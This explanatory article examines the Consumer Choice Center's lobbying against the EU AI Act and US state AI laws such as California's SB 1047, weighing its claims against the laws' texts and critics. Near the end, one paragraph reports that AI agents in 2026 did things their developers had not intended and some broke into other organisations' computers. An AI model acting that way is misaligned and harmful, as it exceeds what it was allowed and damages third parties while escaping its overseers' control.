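# The Consumer Choice Center and its campaign against AI regulation in Europe and the United States

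## What the Consumer Choice Center is and how it came to AI policy

The Consumer Choice Center (CCC) is a libertarian advocacy group headquartered in Washington, D.C. It campaigns in the name of consumers against regulation that it thinks makes products scarcer or more expensive. It has worked on issues including taxis, air fares, sugar taxes, vaping, cannabis, crop science, cryptocurrency and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). It has opposed much of the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that sets duties according to how risky the use of a system is, and many AI laws that American states have passed or debated.

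### Founding and legal structure

The Consumer Choice Center (CCC) dates its launch to February 2017, as a project of Students For Liberty, an American network of libertarian student groups. CCC's *About Us* page adds that the network gave it seed money to start work in Europe and Canada. CCC joined the EU Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbying organisations, on 6 April 2017, according to LobbyFacts' *Consumer Choice Center (CCC)*, a profile that republishes the register's data. It held its Brussels launch that month in a hotel lobby two minutes from the European Parliament, and an Ottawa launch in May. Students For Liberty's *North America May 2017 Update* (2017) lists Maxime Bernier, then a member of the Canadian Parliament, among the speakers in Ottawa.

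At first, CCC and its parent, Students For Liberty, were hard to tell apart. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels organisation that tracks business lobbying and is hostile to CCC, looked into CCC's staff that summer. Its article, which Truthout reprinted as *Big Tobacco and Right-Wing US Billionaires Funding Anti-Regulation Hardliners in the EU* (2017), reported that the two organisations shared a US address and that CCC's managing director and deputy director also held posts at Students For Liberty.

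CCC says it "fully spun off" in 2020 as an independent 501(c)(4) organisation. The US tax authority had approved its tax-exempt status in December 2019, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Consumer Choice Center*, a critical profile by tobacco-control researchers at the University of Bath. Some business ties continued after the separation. CCC's 2021 tax return shows that it paid Students For Liberty more than $170,000 for "operations".

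Section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code exempts "social welfare" organisations from federal income tax. These groups may lobby without limit if the lobbying serves their stated purpose, and they may take some part in elections if that is not their main activity. Charities under section 501(c)(3) face limits on lobbying and may not campaign in elections, but their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, which donors to a 501(c)(4) generally cannot. Neither kind of group normally has to name its donors publicly.

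A second organisation, Consumer Choice Center Europe (CCC Europe), began as Policy Practices Institute Inc., a non-profit registered in Florida in December 2023. It changed its name on 20 March 2024 and entered the EU Transparency Register the same day. The original CCC had left that register in 2022. CCC Europe gives its mission as promoting "innovative, consumer-centric technology and innovation policies" and describes itself as legally separate, with its own projects and funding. However, Tobacco Tactics found that every director and officer CCC Europe lists also holds a role in CCC.

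### The people who speak on AI

Fred Roeder, the managing director of CCC and president of CCC Europe, is a German health economist. He worked with the World Bank on modernising health care in the southern Caucasus, according to *Fred Roeder*, his author page at the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market publisher. The Consumer Choice Center's *Fred Roeder* profile lists consumer goods, health care, the sharing economy and airlines as the industries that interest him, but not AI.

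Yaël Ossowski, the deputy director, reported for the news site Watchdog.org between 2012 and 2015 and was its Florida bureau chief. He later raised money for Students For Liberty. The Consumer Choice Center's *Yaël Ossowski* profile also lists him as a fellow of the Bitcoin Policy Institute.

Egle Markeviciute, head of digital and innovation policy at CCC and secretary of CCC Europe, is the group's main voice on digital rules in Europe. She was a campaign manager and then a registered lobbyist in Lithuania before becoming deputy minister of economy and innovation, according to the Consumer Choice Center's profile *Eglė Markevičiūtė*. When she resigned, her minister credited her decisions with the creation of Lithuania's Innovation Agency, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of the Economy and Innovation's *Neringa Morozaitė-Rasmussen to become new Deputy Minister*. The OECD's speaker biography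 *Egle Markeviciute* records that she co-founded European Students For Liberty in 2011, so her connection with CCC's parent is older than CCC.

James Czerniawski, who handles the American side, started on 1 July 2025 in the new post of head of emerging technology policy. He had been a senior technology analyst at Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, and before that an analyst at the Libertas Institute, which FEE's *James Czerniawski* describes as a free-market think tank in Utah. All four had worked for or helped to found libertarian or free-market organisations before they spoke for CCC on AI.

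### Two ideas of the consumer

Whatever the subject, CCC starts from the view that regulation harms consumers by keeping products off the market or making them more expensive. It wrote in its old EU register entry that regulators keep extending their reach and that this "leads to less consumer choice and usually higher costs." In an interview from about 2019, Freedom Today's *The Consumer Choice Center*, Roeder described the people he has in mind as "the silent majority of consumers that feel confident making their own choices".

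He cited polls that CCC had commissioned or run, and support on social media, as evidence that such a majority exists. Ossowski had told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2017 that CCC was "not a membership-based organisation", though by the time of the interview it had begun to offer a paid annual membership. As far as these accounts show, no body of consumers elects its leadership or sends it delegates.

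BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, is the established consumer lobby in Brussels and works differently from CCC. It dates from 1962 and is a federation of 42 national groups from 31 countries. CCC defined itself against BEUC from the start. A March 2017 item in Politico's Brussels newsletter, which CCC reposted under the title *Consumers for Liberty*, introduced CCC as "set on challenging" BEUC.

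BEUC's *Who we are* names "protection and choice as drivers of consumer markets" and lists what that takes: impartial information, enforceable rights, and redress when something goes wrong. BEUC and CCC disagree over whether consumer confidence depends on regulation. After the Paris AI summit, BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, argued that people will use and benefit from AI only if the law protects them, "which makes regulation essential" (BEUC 2025). CCC holds that consumers are already confident and that regulation hinders that confidence.

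Both accounts describe real losses, since a strict rule can keep a good product off the market and a lax one can let a bad product on. But CCC's kind of claim is harder to check, because people injured by a faulty product can complain or sue, while nobody can identify the customers who missed out on a service that was never launched. Checking it requires a comparison between places with and without the rule, or before and after it, rather than just an assertion that choice has shrunk.

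### From taxis to artificial intelligence

In 2014 Roeder was living in Berlin and using Uber when taxi drivers went on strike against it. A motorcade of 1,000 taxis drove towards the Olympic Stadium. Roeder and two friends had A3 signs printed at a copy shop, one reading "Taxi monopoly is so yesterday", and stood in front of the drivers until the police led them away. "That day I realized that there's no organized lobby for consumers that love choice," he told Freedom Today. Politico reported that the Berlin regulators' later shutdown of Uber was "the key trigger" for founding the group.

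CCC argues that when customers like a new service, the firms it threatens ask the state for help, and the state restricts it. In CCC's view, this leaves customers with the older, more expensive option and benefits the incumbents at customers' expense. CCC often adds that the restriction also makes people less safe. In its register entry, it claimed that drink-driving rose in cities that banned ride-sharing, and that smokers were kept from less harmful products such as vaporisers. This addition is important to the argument because it presents a safety rule as a safety hazard. It is also an empirical claim, and the entry named no city or study to support it.

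AI first appears in the version of the same register entry with accounts for 2020. CCC was running a campaign on the Digital Single Market, the EU's project of removing national barriers to online trade. It wrote that technologies "such as artificial intelligence and the internet of things" promised large gains in productivity and needed fast networks and a single set of digital rules. CCC presented AI as a reason to build infrastructure, not yet as something governments might regulate badly. The EU files it said it was targeting were about food, sugar taxes, health, trade and transport.

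CCC and BEUC agree more about the single market than their rivalry suggests. Reyna, too, wrote in 2025 that the real obstacle to innovation is Europe's failure to remove the barriers that fragment its market. However, CCC supports common rules when they open markets and resists them when they prescribe a product. In October 2021, for example, it objected to a common charging port for electronic devices on the ground that this would hurt innovation. That post is collected on the Consumer Choice Center's *European Union* page, along with a March 2021 piece on whether new EU digital rules would bring "innovation or stagnation" and a July 2022 attack on cryptocurrency surveillance.

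The Consumer Choice Center's list of press releases includes a statement on the AI Act dated 5 February 2024, three days after the ambassadors of the EU's member states approved the text. CCC Europe did not yet exist under that name. In July 2025, the Consumer Choice Center (2025) gave Czerniawski a role in the United States with a brief that lists AI governance first, followed by privacy, online speech, antitrust and copy protection in video games.

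CCC turned next to Germany, where AI is one part of its wider digital programme. It hired Jens Teutrine, a former member of the Bundestag, as its director for the German-speaking countries in March 2026, and on 8 April it filed several entries in the parliament's lobbying register. One of them, the German Bundestag's *Für digitale Verbraucherrechte, Privatsphäre und innovationsfreundliche Plattformregeln* (2026) ("For digital consumer rights, privacy and innovation-friendly platform rules"), names AI among eight areas in which CCC wants rules that are consumer-friendly and open to competition. The three German statutes it cites cover data protection, telecommunications and digital services. Another entry filed that day, the German Bundestag's *Für digitale Privatsphäre, Verschlüsselung und anonyme Nutzung* (2026), is about encryption and age checks.

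### How the group campaigns

CCC mostly produces short material for the press, including releases, opinion articles, videos, a syndicated radio show and a European podcast called *ConsEUmer*. It also runs polls and round tables and gives evidence to legislators, according to the Consumer Choice Center's *Who We Are* page. The Consumer Choice Center's author page *James Czerniawski* lists testimony to a New Hampshire legislative committee in January 2026 alongside articles on American leadership in AI and on data centres and energy bills. In April 2025 the group answered a congressional request for information with *A Consumer-Focused National Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

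Its longer papers tend to argue by contrast. *Red Tape Loss* (2024) sets five innovations, which it associates with the United States and parts of Asia, against five European rules. It pairs space exploration with tethered bottle caps, supersonic flight with flight bans, and artificial intelligence with "more internet restrictions". The pairs are vivid but poor evidence about regulation, because the Center chose both halves of each one, and Europe also has a space programme just as the United States has product rules.

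CCC also targets politicians. Before the 2024 European elections, it surveyed candidates and ranked them on a website called Consumer Champs. According to Tobacco Tactics, CCC asked whether they supported vaping and nicotine pouches as a way to meet the EU's cancer goals, and a yes raised a candidate's score. In 2022, CCC described itself as the secretariat of "MEPs4Innovation", a group of more than 30 members of the European Parliament. The group's work included digital policy, and it seems to have had no official standing in the Parliament.

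Meetings with senior officials look rarer. LobbyFacts lists two with the European Commission under CCC's old registration, one on aviation in June 2019 and one on genetically modified organisms in June 2020. The Commission did not publish meetings with lower-ranking staff in those years, so there may have been others. CCC claims many successes, including legal cannabis in Canada and the defeat of a soda tax in Montreal. Those outcomes had many other supporters, and CCC's list does not show how much it contributed.

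### The laws in dispute

Much American law on AI has come from the states. California's SB 1047 drew the most attention. It would have covered the largest AI models, those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care against "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

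Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject, and courts sometimes infer that it meant to. A moratorium on state AI laws would be a temporary form of preemption. Congress would forbid states to enforce those laws for a fixed number of years, whether or not it had written federal rules to replace them.

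The EU AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, with duties that start in stages, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. It sorts uses of AI by risk:

- A few practices are illegal, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for it in unrelated matters.
- High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties, including risk management, documentation, human oversight and registration. Employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure all fall here, as the National Law Review (2026) lists them.
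- Some systems carry duties of openness. A chatbot's provider must make sure that users know they are talking to a machine, and makers of synthetic images or text must mark them as such.
- Most other uses, spam filters for instance, face few or no new duties.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind that can serve many ends and that underlie the well-known chatbots.

In several of the high-risk uses, the people affected do not choose the product the way a taxi passenger chooses a car. For example, the employer, not the job applicant, picks the software that ranks applications. The harms that CCC counts are fewer choices and higher prices, but a bad ranking harms the applicant in a different way.

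The AI omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) asked legislators in February to reconsider the delay. After the deal in May, BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) complained of "dangerous loopholes", above all the exemption of machinery from closer scrutiny. As of December 2026 the high-risk duties do not yet bind any company, so the forecasts of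 lost products from CCC and safer products from BEUC have not been fully tested.

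## The case against the EU AI Act

CCC set out its objections to the AI Act in February 2024, before the European Parliament's final vote. Egle Markeviciute warned in its statement that the law would "stifle the private sector's ability to innovate" (Consumer Choice Center, 2024). She argued that companies would turn their attention from new products to "extensive compliance lists" and could experiment only in regulatory sandboxes, where a firm develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision. She called this "controlled innovation" and expected it to produce "controlled results – or lack thereof".

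The European Commission had just announced a package for start-ups and small firms that included supercomputers and up to €4 billion from EU research and digital programmes until 2027. Markeviciute saw it as an attempt to pay for what the law would destroy, and said "there will never be enough money to compensate for freedom to act."

The statement is about companies and mentions consumers only in CCC's standard description of itself. *Red Tape Loss*, a December 2024 paper that Fabio Fernandes and Emil Panzaru wrote for CCC, makes the link to consumers. They argue that every rule has an opportunity cost because a company could have used the money and time it spends on complying to make its product better or cheaper, so buyers lose as well.

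The AI chapter of *Red Tape Loss* does not mention the AI Act, which had been in force for four months. It criticises the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the cookie banners on European websites. Fernandes and Panzaru cite an estimate that Europeans spend 575 million hours a year clicking on these banners, which is a little more than an hour for each of about 450 million people. They contrast this with the billions that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft invest in AI in the United States, and with Nvidia's dominance in chip design. The comparison shows that Europe is behind, but not that privacy law is the cause.

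The paper's recommendations are also milder than Markeviciute's statement. Fernandes and Panzaru recommend tax incentives or subsidies for research, and rules fitted to "the actual risks posed by technology". The AI Act also classifies uses by risk, so CCC's disagreement with it must concern which uses count as risky and how strictly they are regulated.

### What companies may test, and for how long

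Markeviciute's claim that the Act's sandboxes allow "experimentation in a vacuum for up to 6 months" is mostly wrong.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into use. A company can build a hiring tool, train it and test it on stored data for years without entering a sandbox. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as on actual job applicants.

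Article 57 requires member states to provide sandboxes, but companies don't have to join one. A company that does join agrees a plan with the regulator, which can include supervised tests in real-world conditions. If the company follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, it avoids fines under the Act. Article 58 ties the length of a company's stay to the complexity and scale of its project, with no six-month limit, and the regulator can extend it.

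The six months come from Article 60, which covers real-world tests outside sandboxes for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit. The company must submit a test plan to the national authority for approval, register the test and, with some exceptions for law enforcement, get the informed consent of the people involved. It can then test for six months, and for six more if it notifies the authority and explains why it needs them.

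A narrower version of Markeviciute's objection still holds. Software companies often release a rough product and improve it as they see how people use it. Once the high-risk duties apply, a start-up with a credit-scoring tool cannot do that in Europe, although one with an AI spam filter still can. "Controlled innovation" fairly describes the credit-scoring start-up's position.

### Late products and the laws behind them

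European consumers have waited for AI products that Americans already had. In June 2024 Apple said it would not release Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, and said that having to make its products work with rivals' products could compromise privacy and security. Apple brought the features to iPhones in the EU the following spring.

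Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in the same month because of a dispute about data protection. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had asked it to delay training its models on the public posts of Facebook and Instagram users. The assistant arrived in March 2025. Google had delayed the European launch of its chatbot Bard for some weeks a year before Meta's postponement, when the AI Act was not yet law, while the same Irish regulator asked about privacy.

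These delays support CCC's general complaint about EU digital rules, but they are not evidence about the AI Act. Advocates tend to conflate the laws. *The Digital Services Act Could Kill AI Overviews in the EU*, published by the American free-market think tank R Street, asserts that "numerous AI features" are already unavailable to Europeans, and its example, Apple's troubles, again involves the DMA. Consumers also had a stake in the regulator's questions in Meta's case, which concerned what the company could do with people's own posts.

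A better example for CCC comes from education. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a 2025 blog essay from Silicon Continent, describes an American entrepreneur who was building a tool that adapts lessons to what each child has not yet understood. He said he would stay out of Europe because the law would soon make such a model illegal. He overstated the restriction, since the Act treats software that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, not as illegal. It does ban one feature the essay mentions, inferring pupils' emotions to respond to their frustration. Still, a founder who expects years of legal work may reasonably choose another market, and European pupils then lose a product that might have helped them. The case is a single anecdote about an unnamed man, but it shows how a law can deter a company before its duties apply.

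### How much the Act burdens innovation

The Act requires most of this work before a product goes on sale. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that lawmakers modelled the Act on Europe's product safety regime. A maker of high-risk AI must therefore show that its system meets the rules before selling it, much as a maker of lifts or toys must.

Zach Meyers, a specialist in EU regulation, agreed with part of CCC's case in *Implementing the AI Act* (2024). He wrote that the law reflects a precautionary approach and "consciously" makes it harder for firms "to be experimental and adaptive". But he also found that many of its duties are flexible. For example, providers of high-risk systems only have to deal with risks that they can "reasonably" reduce or remove, and a system's accuracy only has to be "appropriate".

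Meyers (2025) argues in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that most AI applications will face very few substantive obligations. Companies with high-risk products can follow technical standards that industry helps to write, and regulators will then presume that they comply. This weakens the claim that the whole industry will have to work through compliance checklists.

Meyers does see burdens for the minority of products in the high-risk category. He calls the categories crude because they cover all AI that evaluates learning, however useful. The Commission can also add new uses to the high-risk list, so an investor may fund a lightly regulated product that later becomes subject to heavy duties. Dozens of national authorities will enforce the law and may interpret it differently. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) notes that providers of high-risk systems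 struggle to get the information they need for compliance, particularly when they build on open-source models.

Meyers wrote that technology firms "appear" to have slowed or paused some AI features in Europe at least partly because of the Act, but he named none of them. He doubted that regulation is the main cause of Europe's weakness in technology, noting that American firms are more likely than European ones to report business regulation as a barrier to investment. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, agreed in Kiowa County Press' *European Union AI regulation both model and warning*, putting more weight on Europe's thinner market for technical staff and its lack of finance. If he is right that a shortage of capital helps hold European firms back, Markeviciute was too quick to dismiss public money.

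### BEUC's case for the Act

BEUC regards the Act as a common minimum of protection. In its reply to the Commission's consultation in February 2026, BEUC argued that a company's duties should depend on what its system can do to people's health, safety and rights, rather than on the company's size. A firm with a few hundred employees, it said, can make a credit or recruitment system that affects very large numbers of people.

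BEUC also wants the public to see how companies use the law's exceptions. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide for itself that a system in a high-risk area poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the main duties. The provider must then register the system and give its reasons. The Commission proposed dropping this registration to reduce paperwork. BEUC replied that the saving would be negligible because providers had to write down their reasons anyway, while regulators and outside groups would no longer see how often companies exempt themselves. Like CCC, it also appealed to competition, arguing that honest firms would bear the full cost of the rules and lose business to firms that abused the exemption.

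CCC and BEUC differ most over who should bear the burden of proof. Fernandes and Panzaru object to rules that restrict a technology because it "could constitute a problem", and would have regulators wait for evidence of harm. BEUC wants companies to show that a sensitive system is safe before people are exposed to it. Waiting works well enough when the harm is visible, as with a phone that overheats, but a rejected job applicant seldom learns that software ranked the applications, let alone that it ranked them wrongly. Without the records the Act requires, much of the evidence CCC asks for would never exist. This is a good argument for record-keeping and registration, but it does not justify every duty in the high-risk list.

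### The Brussels Effect

Markeviciute said in her statement that the Act "will be considered a success only if it becomes a global standard", and she saw little sign of that. Yaël Ossowski made the same point about the "Brussels Effect", the spread of EU rules beyond Europe because global firms adopt them everywhere. He named South Korea, Singapore, the Philippines, Britain, the United States and China as countries that were taking their own approaches.

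Adoption by other countries is an odd test of a consumer law, which could protect Europeans well even if nobody copied it. South Korea also turned out to be a poor example, because its parliament passed a broad AI law in December 2024, with extra duties for "high-impact" uses. The law took effect in January 2026.

By late 2025 CCC was worried about the opposite outcome. Its article *The US Must Restrain Brussels to Win the AI Race* describes the AI Act, the DMA and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, as "a template for global governance and leverage". It urges the Trump administration to use trade deals to stop other countries from following the EU, and calls for a single federal AI standard for them to follow instead. CCC does not explain the change, but the two positions are compatible if EU influence grew in the meantime, or if Ossowski meant governments and the later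 article refers to companies.

Little of the article's evidence concerns AI rules. It praises trade deals in which Malaysia and Cambodia rejected discriminatory taxes on digital services. It cites a finding that EU fines on American technology companies in 2024 equalled 20 percent of the EU's tariff revenue, but none of those fines can have come from the AI Act, whose first prohibitions applied only in February 2025. It also quotes an estimate that EU rules cost American companies about $98 billion a year, but doesn't give the AI Act's share. As in *Red Tape Loss*, CCC applies one argument to all EU digital law, including the AI Act. EU Tech Loop, an online outlet that CCC Europe supports, describes itself more mildly in Cision's *EU Tech Loop*, where it recognises "the importance of sound regulatory practices" for both innovation and consumers.

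Some evidence suggests that the Act reaches beyond Europe. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* reported in July 2026 on the Act's effect on firms outside the bloc. But companies can also respond by treating Europe separately. *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets*, from the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, argues that the EU still has great influence over technology rules, but that firms are increasingly prepared to withhold new services from Europeans or offer them a worse version. If the effect fades, firms might also pass the cost of compliance on to European customers alone. For a group that speaks for consumers, the risk of worse services and higher prices is a stronger argument than the one about American leadership, at least where European consumers are concerned.

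### The AI omnibus

The EU began to loosen the Act before most of it applied. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had criticised EU digital rules, called for the high-risk stage to be suspended until its drawbacks were clearer. The same month Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter inside the Commission, told a Swiss newspaper that he now doubted "whether AI technology should be regulated at all". Their doubts lend CCC's case more weight than its own papers do, because both men know how the EU works.

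The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, the Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council of member states adopted it on 29 June. The largest change was to postpone the high-risk duties. According to The Stack's *EU kicks AI Act's strictest regs down the road*, legislators also delayed the sandboxes, the supervised testing that Markeviciute found too confining.

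The changes narrowed the law as well as delaying it. AI in machinery now falls under the rules for that sector. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains that, for other sectors, a new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where the sector's own law protects people at least as well. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the changes would "make it easier to innovate without lowering the bar on safety".

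BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) disputes this. People will deal with hiring, credit and insurance systems without the promised safeguards for more than a year longer. BEUC also points out that the machinery rules were not written with AI in mind. In May, it had also objected to the Commission's new power to exempt systems later and to wider use of sensitive personal data. The Commission's reason for the wider use was that companies may need to know people's ethnicity, for example, to find out whether a system discriminates. BEUC thinks that other methods can detect bias and that companies will be tempted to reuse the data.

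The delay may also have a lasting effect. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* pointed out before the final deal that, under Article 111, systems already on the market when the duties begin need not comply unless their makers significantly modify them. A later start date therefore lets more systems qualify for this exemption.

BEUC did win some points. Providers must still register systems that they exempt from the high-risk duties, though with less information than before. Medical devices and toys stay within the Act. From 2 December 2026, the omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban is a response to the thousands of sexualised images that users made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to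 change?* (2026) reported that the rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August.

CCC had asked for lighter rules, and the omnibus eased some of them, but reporters attributed the change to pressure from others. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), in *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback*, named the largest technology companies, and a news report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU: Council & Parliament agree to water down AI Act* pointed to businesses that had complained of overlapping rules and red tape. CCC's agreement with the direction of the change is not evidence that it helped cause it.

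## The case against state AI laws and against fears of catastrophe

In the United States, CCC has mainly targeted the states. In the summer of 2024 it opposed SB 1047, California's bill on the largest AI models. In CCC's *California threatens the future of open source tech and AI*, Yaël Ossowski warned that the bill "would bring virtually all development to a grinding halt" and said Californians "cannot surrender to doomer fantasies". He objected that developers would have to take their work through government bureaucracies and meet standards "that are neither clear nor realistic". He was most alarmed by the new liability he foresaw for open-source developers, who publish models that anyone can download and change.

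Ossowski was milder elsewhere in the statement. He granted that "we all understand the safety concerns that surround AI tools" and hoped lawmakers would revise the bill. But in its introduction to his remarks, CCC called on them to reject the bill's mandates.

CCC's page has no date, but LegalReader's *California Threatens the Future of Open Source Tech and AI* (2024), a repost from 18 July, dates the statement to the week of 8 July. The legislature did not vote on the bill that week. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, lists amendments on 3 July and nothing more until a hearing on 7 August, so the 3 July text is the version to check Ossowski's claims against.

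### What the bill would have done to two developers

That text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", those above the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3×10^25 operations.

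No model on the market at the time met the test. The law firm Foley (2024) named Google's Gemini Ultra as the largest, at an estimated 5×10^25 operations, half the threshold. Another firm, Orrick (2024), concluded that the bill was "unlikely to impact most businesses developing or using AI". Ossowski's phrase "virtually all development" was therefore a gross exaggeration. But Foley expected models to cross the threshold within a year. From 2027, a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, could also have changed the computing thresholds, though not the $100 million figure.

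Suppose three programmers download an open model and spend $50,000 on computing to turn it into a free translation tool. Foley put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $100 million, so $50,000 would buy 5×10^22 operations, one six-hundredth of the fine-tuning threshold. The programmers would not have had to write a safety plan, file a certificate or pay for an audit.

Coders might still have lost access to some open models. Before releasing a covered model, its maker would have needed "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor versions derived from it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company cannot control what strangers do with a model once they have a copy, so it might have decided not to publish. The R Street Institute made this objection in a coalition letter. It conceded that the bill banned no existing open-source model but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing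 out" of open-source AI near the frontier. The bill's sponsors answered in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could release a covered model openly after safety tests. Ossowski was right that open source was at risk, but the liability would have fallen on the makers of very large models, not on the "intelligent and creative coders" he described.

Now take a laboratory that spends $200 million to train a model with 2×10^26 operations. Before training, it would have had to:

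- protect the model against theft,
- build in a way to shut it down, and
- write a safety protocol and send a copy to the Frontier Model Division.

Before releasing a model, the laboratory would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and add safeguards, and it could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. After release, it would have had to certify its compliance under penalty of perjury, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor every year. A first violation could have cost it up to 10 percent of its computing bill, or $20 million, and a later one up to 30 percent, or $60 million.

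The laboratory did not need an official's permission to release its model, and its first certificate was due up to 30 days after the release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) stressed that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime" and called its requirements "not onerous", but Foley thought the oversight could substantially slow new models from the leading developers. Slower releases by a handful of companies would harm consumers, but much less than a halt would.

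The legislature did revise the bill in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed the changes:

- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties, and no agency could alter that figure.
- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and its main tasks went to an existing agency.
- The perjury penalty went too, and companies would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.
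- "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law.

Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* also makes a concession to Ossowski's complaint about unrealistic standards. The July text required developers to specify their tests before training, and Calvin accepted that this "might not be possible". The amended bill instead required a record of the tests before release.

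These changes met several of the objections in CCC's statement, but Calvin attributed them to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers, and did not mention CCC. Other campaigners thought the legislature had given away too much. In *California SB 1047*, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) complained that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

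### "Doomer fantasies"

In this debate, "doomer" is a mocking term for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity. Ossowski's use of it blurs the difference between two independent claims, that an AI catastrophe is unlikely and that SB 1047 was a poor way to prevent one.

CCC argued only that the law was a poor remedy because it would burden developers, discourage open-source work and drive companies elsewhere. Ossowski did not argue that catastrophe was unlikely. He did not discuss biological weapons, attacks on power grids or any other harm named in the bill, and he cited no expert who doubted them. A year later he wrote that wanting more guardrails on AI was "a reasonable position", while mocking the podcaster Joe Rogan for worrying about "killer AI".

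Other opponents made a better case against the remedy. In remarks quoted by From the New World, Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, said that the bill's thresholds had no scientific basis, that it would make developers liable for what others did with their models, and that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks. She also saw little evidence behind the bill. Newsom vetoed it without dismissing the danger. According to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities."

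The jibe had some basis, since the committee's 2024 analysis mentioned "human extinction". But the bill dealt with smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes $500 million in damage. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this reply in *In Support of SB 1047*, writing that nobody has to be a "Yudkowskyan doomer" to support the bill, a reference to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known predictor of extinction by AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's models, called the risks "very real" and wanted a law "with real teeth", according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

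Even if catastrophe is unlikely, a cheap precaution against it can be worth having, as with fire insurance. CCC would therefore have to show that the precautions cost more than the reduction in risk was worth. Supporters thought the precautions cost little because the leading companies already claimed to run similar tests. Wiener, the bill's author, argued that a law was still necessary because voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public."

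In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, repeatedly did things their developers had not intended, and some broke into other organisations' computers. These incidents make it hard to call loss of control over AI agents a fantasy, though they don't show that mass casualties are likely. The July text of California's SB 1047 would have addressed such events by making developers report any case in which a covered model acted without a user asking it to and so raised the risk of critical harm. Nobody can say whether the bill would have prevented the 2026 incidents, but they strengthen the case for compulsory reporting, because without it the public depends on companies' willingness to disclose their own failures.

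### The argument for federal preemption

CCC argues more broadly that states should not regulate AI models at all for now. Ossowski made this case in CCC's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. He counted over 1,000 state bills on AI and warned that companies would have to comply with the rules of 50 jurisdictions. The biggest states would set the rules for everyone, because a company that sells across the country will usually build one product to California's standard rather than several. CCC calls this the California Spillover Effect, a domestic version of the Brussels Effect, and had earlier applied the idea to energy policy. Ossowski wanted a national framework eventually, but "only when we know how to do it".

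The spillover argument has merit, because a person in Kansas cannot vote out a Californian legislator whose law changes the products sold in Kansas. Spillover is also likely to be strong for large AI models, because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, and it cannot run safety tests before training for Californians alone.

But spillover is in tension with Ossowski's other warning, that companies will withhold products from some states and leave residents with "terrible products geoblocked" according to where they live. If companies follow California's rules everywhere, they don't need 50 versions, and Kansans get the same product as Californians. If they sell different versions in different states, California's rules don't affect Kansans. Some laws can have one effect and some the other, but CCC does not say which.

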